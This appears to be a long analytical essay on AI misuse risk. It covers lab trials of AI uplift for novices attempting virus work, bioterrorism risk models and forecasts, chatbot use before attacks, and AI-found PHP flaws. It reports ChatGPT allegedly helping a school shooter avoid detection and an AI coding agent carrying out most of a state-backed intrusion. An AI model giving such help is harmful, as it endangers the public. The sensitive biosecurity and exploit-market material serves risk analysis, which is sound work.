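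In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might be the easiest way to show what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it's not clear that more effort would have helped. Success may depend on knowing what to ask. An expert can spot a bad suggestion and ask a pointed follow-up question, while a novice may do neither.

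This makes it harder to rate risk with written tests. Developers who infer uplift from how a model scores without a user will tend to overestimate what today's average novice can do with it, but their estimates may be more accurate for the growing number of people who are good at using AI. METR therefore warns that a trial measures the model and its users together and could underestimate real-world danger, because people outside the trial have months to learn and others may build tools that make the model easier to use.

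### Is tacit knowledge the real barrier?

The laboratory result fits an older argument that know-how, more than information, limits who can make a biological weapon. Two scholars often cited in this debate are Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and Kathleen Vogel, who sat on the advisory board for the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues, citing Ouagrham-Gormley, call specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to such weapons.

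If this is right, it supports the best argument for confinement, which is that a system that only writes reports can't lower a practical barrier. But Hong and colleagues warn against applying their result to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

SecureBio's scientists think that people rely too heavily on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

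They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems.

These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, classmates and years of practice. A person working in secret would lack most of that help. The trial is a better guide because its participants worked without human guidance, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But only 12% of that group produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA, even though the researchers had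 supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

Another reply is that an AI model can coach someone through a failed attempt. Much so-called tacit knowledge may be advice that people could put into words but rarely do, and a model might supply it on request. The six days that AI users saved in growing cells are modest evidence that such coaching works. If it does, a model that only gives information raises *d* as well as *k*, which lowers a barrier that defenders of confinement expected to hold.

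### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

This reply depends on the advice being right, and in the summer of 2025 it often wasn't. SecureBio and RAND researchers later reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the DNA task, on which the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group.

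Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of the 77 people in that group went on to succeed, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed the obvious explanation for the failures.

But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

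These figures give rough estimates for both parts of the formula. In the AI group, *k* was about 0.38 (29 of 77 people had a workable plan) and *d* was about 0.41 (12 of those 29 carried it out). Their product is the 16% who succeeded. Under the original coding, 56 of the 77 had chosen the correct materials, which would make *k* about 0.73 and *d* only about 0.21. Lack of knowledge was therefore a much bigger obstacle than it had seemed, and lack of practical skill was a smaller one.

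If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench, so *d* could be lower for the others. Even by this account, practical skill was a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

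Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices in particular. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, though the newer models were answering old transcripts, and nobody carried out their answers at the bench.

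### What is known about newer models

Tests suggest that 2026 models still have trouble with the untidy parts of laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug discovery and genomics research and asked them to decide what experiment to do next. The researchers graded the answers against criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five tested, met about 41% of the criteria.

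The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply that hint without thinking, but a novice wouldn't know what to say. The test involved no novices, and Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners in this area.

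Models may be far more useful to experts than to novices. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 devised changes that made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests models on 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. The company thought existing tests might miss the ambiguity of everyday results because they use images chosen for scientific papers.

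Testing a model alone takes far less time than running a trial with people. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. A METR author suggests repeating such trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the results of the quicker written tests correctly.

The author also wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Those studies would matter more than another trial with novices for judging whether confining AI to information gathering bounds misuse risk, because trained specialists already have most of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

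## Risk models and forecasts

The trials counted right answers and finished tasks. To estimate harm from such results, researchers must also judge how many people would want to misuse the help, how many of them would avoid being caught, and how many people a successful attack would kill. There is little data on most of these questions, so researchers rely on expert opinion.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a common basic formula for the risk in a year, *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm a successful attempt causes. An attack has several stages and the attacker has to get through all of them, so *P* is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. If an AI system doubles the chance of getting through one stage and leaves everything else unchanged, it doubles the risk.

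The earlier formula, *k* × *d*, is a two-stage version of *P*. Confining AI to information gathering would bound the risk only if it kept some factor near zero for every user. It doesn't, because a person can carry out each stage with the system's advice.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the sceptical point that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm. A risk model that multiplies a factor for each part can account for this, since a low value for any factor keeps the product low.

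*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to put numbers on the factors in a risk model. Researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change if an AI model reached a given score on a test. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combines the values to produce a spread of possible risks.

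### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model of this type for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. The model covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

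He counts only potential attackers with enough money to try, and divides them into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. For each group he estimates the share who could do the technical work, the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year.

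The AI-assisted case assumes that AI passes two tests. In one, a trial finds that AI enables a further 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's estimates, with the AI-assisted value after the arrow where it differs. The last row is the product of the others.

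| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the technical work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get through | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

For PhDs without AI, the calculation is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003, or about 0.0060 attacks a year. Adding the three groups gives 0.0087 attacks a year, or one every 115 years. With AI the total is 0.0688, or one every 15 years. Righetti thinks about 20% of attacks would spread into an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. His own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that draw each factor from a range, so they need not match these results exactly.

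Righetti's results tables label the 67% and 33% as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his text defines the same factor as the share who succeed. The baseline comes to about 0.17% under either definition, so it can't be used to tell which is right. The AI-assisted case comes to 1.4% if the percentages are the share who succeed and 2.4% if they are the share who fail. The label is almost certainly a mistake, because 1.4% is much closer to 1.05%.

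Righetti also gives three different figures for the share of novices who would get through. His summary has 33%, his later tables have 26%, and one sentence has 50%. Using 26% gives results of 0.16% and 1.1%, which are even closer to what he reports.

He assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average, and reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying his central estimates gives nearly twice as many, about 3,800 and 26,000, probably because he reports the median of the simulations, while a few enormous epidemics raise the average. By either calculation, the increase is in the thousands of deaths, which is the scale OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

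### Where the increase comes from

In this model, PhDs account for 70% of the expected attacks without AI. With AI, they account for 18% and STEM graduates account for 63%. AI adds risk here mainly by making a small share of STEM graduates, a very large group, competent.

Whether confinement bounds misuse risk depends partly on specialists who lack one piece of knowledge, but there are too few of them to raise the average much. If AI doubled the PhDs' rate of technical success and helped nobody else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.17% to 0.29%.

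None of the increase requires the AI to act. Righetti calls the two abilities "AI Lab Coach", which teaches laboratory skills and helps people work out why an experiment failed, and "AI Ops Coach", which helps them plan. He doesn't specify how a system would do this, and one of his examples is an agent that automates part of the research. But people still do the laboratory work and carry out the attack. A system that could act might raise the numbers further, and confinement would prevent only that further increase.

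Righetti assumes that advice on planning doesn't raise the share of people who get through, because two effects roughly cancel out. The advice helps, but people who manage the technical work only because of AI are probably less able than the few who would have managed it anyway.

Righetti guesses that AI would double people's willingness to attempt an attack, reasoning that more would try if they knew it made success more likely. The doubling accounts for nearly half the increase, since the AI-assisted result would be 0.8% without it. One reviewer considered raising willingness but decided that doing so was too speculative.

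He also estimates how quickly would-be attackers give up, using past plots, a survey, and data on diets and gym membership. Of those who put in a month of effort, he thinks about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. AI would therefore have to make novices competent within three to six months to have a large effect. That threshold is demanding, but because few people would keep going for a year, saving time matters more than it first appears.

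The laboratory trial provided no evidence that mid-2025 models met the first test, and a ten-percentage-point gain is near the top of its 95% interval. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the time allowed were different.

In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. For this scenario, Righetti estimates a 1.3% annual chance of an epidemic and about 52,000 expected deaths. The number of capable people is the same as before, and most of the extra deaths come from worse epidemics. Information could therefore increase the maximum harm a user could cause, as well as the number of users who could cause harm.

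### How uncertain the estimates are

Righetti's 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the first interval is above his central estimate of the risk with AI, so someone could accept his model and still think the risk without AI is already higher than that estimate.

The ratio between the risk estimates with and without AI is more trustworthy than either estimate, because the same unknowns affect both. If people are ten times less willing to attack than he assumes, both estimates fall to a tenth and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. But the ratio still depends on the assumed ten-point gain and on the guess about willingness.

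Evidence about people's willingness to attempt an attack is among the weakest. Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with STEM degrees based on past cases, and about 0.1 based on a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents. Survey answers for the same group ranged from under 0.01 to 100, and he suspects that some respondents misread the question. Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. Records suggest about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts he spoke to believed the true number was above ten a year.

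Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%). That is lower than Righetti's estimate, but the proportional increase is similar. One reviewer didn't expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought that the cost of equipment and supplies would limit any increase. A third pointed out that someone who is good at the science may be terrible at keeping a plot secret.

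The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates, which may have moved their answers closer to his. He chose this approach to give them more information than ordinary survey respondents get.

Righetti also warned the reviewers that multiplying probabilities in a chain like this tends to give answers that are too low, because people forget that anyone who has passed a hard stage is probably able and determined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a single number for a stage understates the risk if an attacker has several ways through it. If a burglar has a 20% chance at each of three doors, and the chances are independent, he has a 49% chance of getting in.

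### Asking forecasters directly

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the overall risk directly instead of calculating it by multiplication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

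The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test. Most respondents didn't expect this until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. This is hard to explain, because novices' actual success is much stronger evidence of danger than a high test score. The gap between the medians may be noise, and some experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI would help trained virologists too, but one would still expect the second scenario to look considerably worse.

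In the same scenario, the experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would protect their models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, which would limit what people could learn from them. The law would also require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, which would limit what people could buy. Neither safeguard depends on preventing AI from taking actions. The experts expected these policies to remove most of the added risk, but their estimate assumes that the safeguards work.

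The survey results are close to Righetti's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because he used answers from the same survey to help set several of his factors and recruited his five superforecasters from among its respondents. The survey also set a higher threshold for deaths than Righetti's model and covered any human-caused epidemic, while his model covers only lone attackers.

### Forecasts after the laboratory trial

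The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 77 people before the results of the laboratory trial came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. Parry and colleagues found that most had expected AI to help much more than it did. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. In the trial, 6.6% finished them with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

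Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so some of the difference may be due to chance. In another of the institute's projects, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions with known answers. It is therefore not obvious which group's forecasts to trust most.

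After seeing the trial results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This change is small given how large the surprise was. One reason may be that the question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and an accident at a professional laboratory has little to do with what novices can learn from AI. Many respondents may also have thought that other barriers mattered more than laboratory skill.

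Parry and colleagues then asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. The median estimate was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The median was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

The 0.7% doesn't fit well with the respondents' earlier answers. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. When asked to suppose that 25% had succeeded, the median forecaster gave more than twice that risk. Medians can mislead here, since a different person may be in the middle each time. But something similar happened with the virology test. The experts in the first survey had said that a top score would raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the second survey, held after o3 had achieved that score,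 began with a median risk estimate of 0.3%. The respondents and the exact questions differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. It still seems likely that people give higher risk estimates when someone describes a worrying result to them than when it actually happens.

Respondents expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the November 2026 review of the trial's transcripts, which traced many failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give, so they might now expect a faster rise.

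### Why nobody can check the numbers soon

Forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the first round of the trial survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The middle half of the answers moved much closer together after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement presumably reflects evidence, but people also tend to move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right.

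Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which of Righetti's estimates is correct. The chance of that outcome is 98.5% under his baseline of 0.15% a year and 90% under his AI-assisted figure of 1.05%. A single attack would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be much use.

Some analysts avoid precise figures for this reason. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the vocabulary of British intelligence assessments, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. It rates AI help with planning as "likely or probable" to raise two of the three factors behind expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and as a "realistic possibility" for the third, with moderate confidence. Such ratings are harder to mistake for measurements, but they are also harder to use because nobody can multiply them or compare them with the cost of a safeguard.

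A quantitative model can at least show which assumptions matter most. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' technical success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. This gives developers a reason to watch for signs that AI is making attacks more attractive, even if the totals are wrong by a factor of ten.

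### Attackers who do research

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to calculating risk by multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. They argue that this works for earthquakes and engine failures, but that terrorists learn and adapt. If attackers read a defender's ranking of attacks by risk, they may make it wrong by avoiding the attacks at the top, or make it right by choosing the first one because they are unsure what would work.

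Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either one.

An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect B. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and switches to A. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000, so the attacker's access to this information changes the best defence from protecting B alone to protecting both.

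Righetti's model fixes the kind of attack in advance, so it leaves out any help an AI research assistant might give in choosing between attacks. Bostrom thought that having to search for a workable attack protected people, and an assistant makes it easier to look things up. Righetti also warns that other forms of biological misuse would add to his total.

Research might also deter an attacker and still make a successful attack more likely. If the attacker in the example can investigate both targets, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither would work and gives up. But on Brown and Cox's numbers, the chance of a successful attack is 72%, against 60% when he can investigate neither, because he no longer wastes his one attempt on a plan that would fail. Brown and Cox describe this as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, even though it leads to more deaths.

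Brown and Cox recommend that defenders work out the range of probabilities that an attacker's research could produce, then choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the example, that means protecting both targets lightly, which keeps the expected loss to at most 144,000 lives. If defenders protected only B, the expected loss could be as high as 342,000.

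## Recorded cases of AI used for information before an attack

Since January 2025, police and prosecutors have described several cases in which attackers did part of their research with a chatbot. These cases show that some users are willing to act, which risk modelers would otherwise have to guess. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot's answers mattered.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. He shot himself just before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged.

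In the days before he blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, the man spent about an hour asking ChatGPT many questions, according to Tom's Hardware. Police said the questions covered explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune (2025). The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". He told reporters it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device, according to MPR News (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity, according to *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025).

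The sheriff and OpenAI could both be right. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the answers were crucial to the planning, but an answer can be crucial and still be easy to find elsewhere. Nobody knows how Livelsberger would have done with a search engine instead, so the uplift can't be measured. He would probably have managed, since he was a Green Beret, a member of the US Army's special forces, and had deployed twice to Afghanistan.

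McMahill thought the attacker had planned something more damaging, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force. Experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was cause for concern, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

### Palm Springs, May 2025

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured many others and destroyed the clinic, according to the US Department of Justice. In June prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with providing material support to terrorists (The New York Times, *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing*, 2025).

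The criminal complaint mentions research with an AI chatbot, but news reports differ on who did it. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that Bartkus did the research three days before Park came to stay with him in late January, while Fox News attributes the chatbot searches to Park. The first account is more specific and probably right. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that the chatbot discussion was about how to create the most powerful blast.

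The charges concerned what Park supplied rather than the chatbot's answers, and there are reasons to doubt that the chatbot was decisive. Park allegedly sent Bartkus chemicals and spent two weeks running experiments with him in a garage. That would have given Bartkus materials and practice, which a system confined to information gathering can't provide. But the chatbot research came first and may have shaped the experiments. Park died in custody that June, so the complaint was never tested at trial.

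### Two cases from 2026

One set of allegations concerns the mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. In December, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reported on new court filings that quote chats between ChatGPT and the alleged shooter. According to the filings, OpenAI did not alert the authorities to the plans despite internal warnings. *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the quoted logs show ChatGPT helping a teenager evade detection.

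The filings come from a lawsuit, so they contain the parts of the conversation that one side chose to quote. If they are accurate, the help differed in kind from the help in Las Vegas. A person needs little technical knowledge to carry out a shooting, but must avoid being stopped beforehand. In the earlier formula, advice on avoiding detection raises *d* (the chance of carrying out the plan), not *k* (the chance of getting the knowledge). Righetti assumed that AI advice on planning would not raise the share of attackers who get past the police and similar obstacles. One case can't refute an assumption about averages, but this one suggests that the risk of getting caught, which should protect the public whether or not an AI is confined, may depend partly on the information an attacker has.

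The chats also left a record with the company, which reading a library book would not have done. This gives the developer of a commercial chatbot a chance to notice when someone uses it to plan an attack.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. Prosecutors told reporters that he had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). Such requests may indicate what someone had in mind, and a story could conceivably encourage him. But it is hard to see what knowledge he needed from ChatGPT, so even if the charge is proved, the case would be weak evidence that information from AI makes people more able to do harm.

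### Hackers who ask and hackers who delegate

Some hackers ask AI about their targets and about known flaws, then do the hacking themselves. Others have an AI agent carry out the operation. An AI confined to gathering information could help only the first group.

Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups were using its Gemini model mainly for research, fixing code and writing content. Iranian groups, the heaviest users, researched defence organisations and known vulnerabilities. Google concluded that the groups were becoming more productive but had not yet gained new capabilities. OpenAI had reached a similar view a year earlier about state-linked groups using its own models. These reports suggest that AI mostly saved skilled attackers some time, which is evidence against the claim that information from AI is dangerous, at least for the models of that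 time.

Anthropic reported a case of the second kind in November 2025. A group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Confining the AI to information gathering would have prevented the operation in that form, because the agent had to run tools against other people's computers.

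So far this comparison favours confinement, and it fits the wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which is mostly about automation. But it leaves out that a hacker can also ask an AI about flaws nobody has discovered yet.

### What knowledge of an unpatched flaw is worth

A security flaw is often a small mistake in a huge amount of code, and finding it can take experts months. A written description removes most of that search. Until the software's maintainers issue a fix, every user is exposed to anyone who has read the description.

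Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how a researcher named Kues used an OpenAI model to find flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, and combine them into a working exploit, a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw. The automated process took just over ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. Kues thought a person would have needed weeks or months. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for an exploit of this type.

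A seller can collect that money without attacking anyone, so the buyer is paying for information. The $25 doesn't include Kues's own skill. The process probably involved steps a confined assistant couldn't take, such as trying out attacks on a test copy, but the end product was something a person could read, sell or use.

Information about a software flaw can be dangerous even when it falls far short of a full description. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers who maintain software not to publish a fix early, because a title that names the problem "is the disclosure". It also warns against "vague teasers, which invite people to go looking", which Bostrom would class as an attention hazard. Maintainers who want to announce a coming security release are advised to give the date and nothing about the flaw. The foundation published the guide on 19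 August 2026, two months before its own software became a clear example of this danger.

### How word of the PHP flaws got out

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. One of its two critical flaws had been known since an outside security audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers worried that a fix would break other software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take control of a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted over many months.

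In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a way to exploit an old PHP bug while auditing PHP's source code with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a programme that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wiz, Google's security company, independently found the same two flaws some weeks later using Google and OpenAI models. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, AI-assisted researchers turned the old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

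*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the maintainers and companies involved kept the flaws secret because AI models can quickly turn news of a flaw into an attack. They planned to publish the details and fixes together on Thursday 22 October.

The flaws stayed secret until the Tuesday. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post that soon came down, but screenshots of it had already spread. Images of an attack tool called PHP2Shell also leaked, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward to Wednesday.

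Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The public leak was therefore closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard, because people learned that an attack was possible but little reliable information about how to do it. That was enough for cyber agencies in Britain and the EU to advise organisations to take systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites, and Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline.

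### What attackers did with the knowledge

Attacks came quickly, but hardly any worked. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. A day later Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, quoted specialists who thought that most of the exploits in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. The protections and settings on real servers made those exploits fail.

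By 26 October, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. He had deliberately configured the decoys to make the attack easy. Two days later, there was still no known mass attack. The monitoring firm GreyNoise had logged about 209,000 attempts against its own sensors and confirmed two successes, both from one address, according to its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

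Publication raised *k* in the formula for almost everyone at once, but *d* stayed close to zero for most of them. AI does not seem to have closed that gap in the first week. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" (tokens are the units in which companies bill for AI use), but when asked whether reliable, indiscriminate attacks were happening, he answered with a firm no. This supports the view that knowing about a danger is far from being able to use it.

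It isn't a bound, because *d* was not low for everyone. The security firm VulnCheck developed a way past one of the main protections, which it called far from trivial. The head of another firm, Trail of Bits, described its unreleased exploit as production-grade, meaning it works on servers as companies normally run them. Both firms were defenders, but an attacker with the same skill could presumably have done the same and would have had many targets. On 22 October, a day after the fix came out, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and about one million were running a fixed one.

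Some people may also have known before the public did. Amazon found signs of attempted attacks from 17 October, three days before the leak. It isn't clear who was behind the attempts.

The early alarm was exaggerated in places. Two security firms reported successful or suspected attacks and later withdrew the link to PHP. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster doesn't settle that question, because the shutdowns and the rush to install fixes may have helped prevent one.

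### The same finding allowed the repair

The PHP flaws were dangerous before any AI described them, because they had been in the software for years and a criminal could have found them first. A demonstration that someone could use the flaw to seize a server ended the delay over the fix. That demonstration was also the most hazardous information in the case. An AI that refused to look for such flaws would have left this one unfixed.

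OpenAI calls this head start a "Defender's Window". *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of the response, describes two months of work with maintainers, researchers and security providers. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement. According to OpenAI, the wider programme gives researchers the company's models to find and repair flaws in other widely used projects, including Python and the download tool cURL.

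OpenAI sells the models in question, so it has an interest in this interpretation. Calif, which had used only generally available models, was more restrained and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. That still leaves some cause for concern, because an attacker with the same expertise could have bought the same help.

A fix also protects only those who install it, and *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) discusses why PHP fixes take longer to reach servers than browser updates take to reach users. Much therefore depends on who learns of a flaw first. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for flaws found by AI that leaves maintainers to decide who learns of them first. Preventing the AI from acting would not have helped in this case, because the danger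 came from people talking.

The defenders' advantage may not carry over to other fields. Once programmers know about a flaw in PHP, they can remove it from every copy within days or months. Research on a disease can lead to a vaccine, but protecting people that way takes much longer.

### How much the cases can show

The four violent cases became known because someone died and investigators or lawyers read the chat history. Such records leave out people who gave up after a chatbot refused, as well as people who got useful help and were not caught. Developers' reports have a similar gap, because a company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service. Some of these omissions make the risk look larger than it is and others make it look smaller, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is greater.

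The number of such cases would also rise as chatbots spread, whether or not the answers helped attackers. If a third of adults use a chatbot, for example, then about a third of attackers would have used one too, just as nearly all of them have used a search engine.

The violent cases also involved ordinary chatbots rather than deep research assistants. They are still relevant because the chatbots contributed text, as a research assistant would. A research assistant might have helped more, since it searches longer and reads obscure sources. But none of these attackers seems to have needed an obscure source, and the information Livelsberger wanted was largely available by search. The harm fell far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

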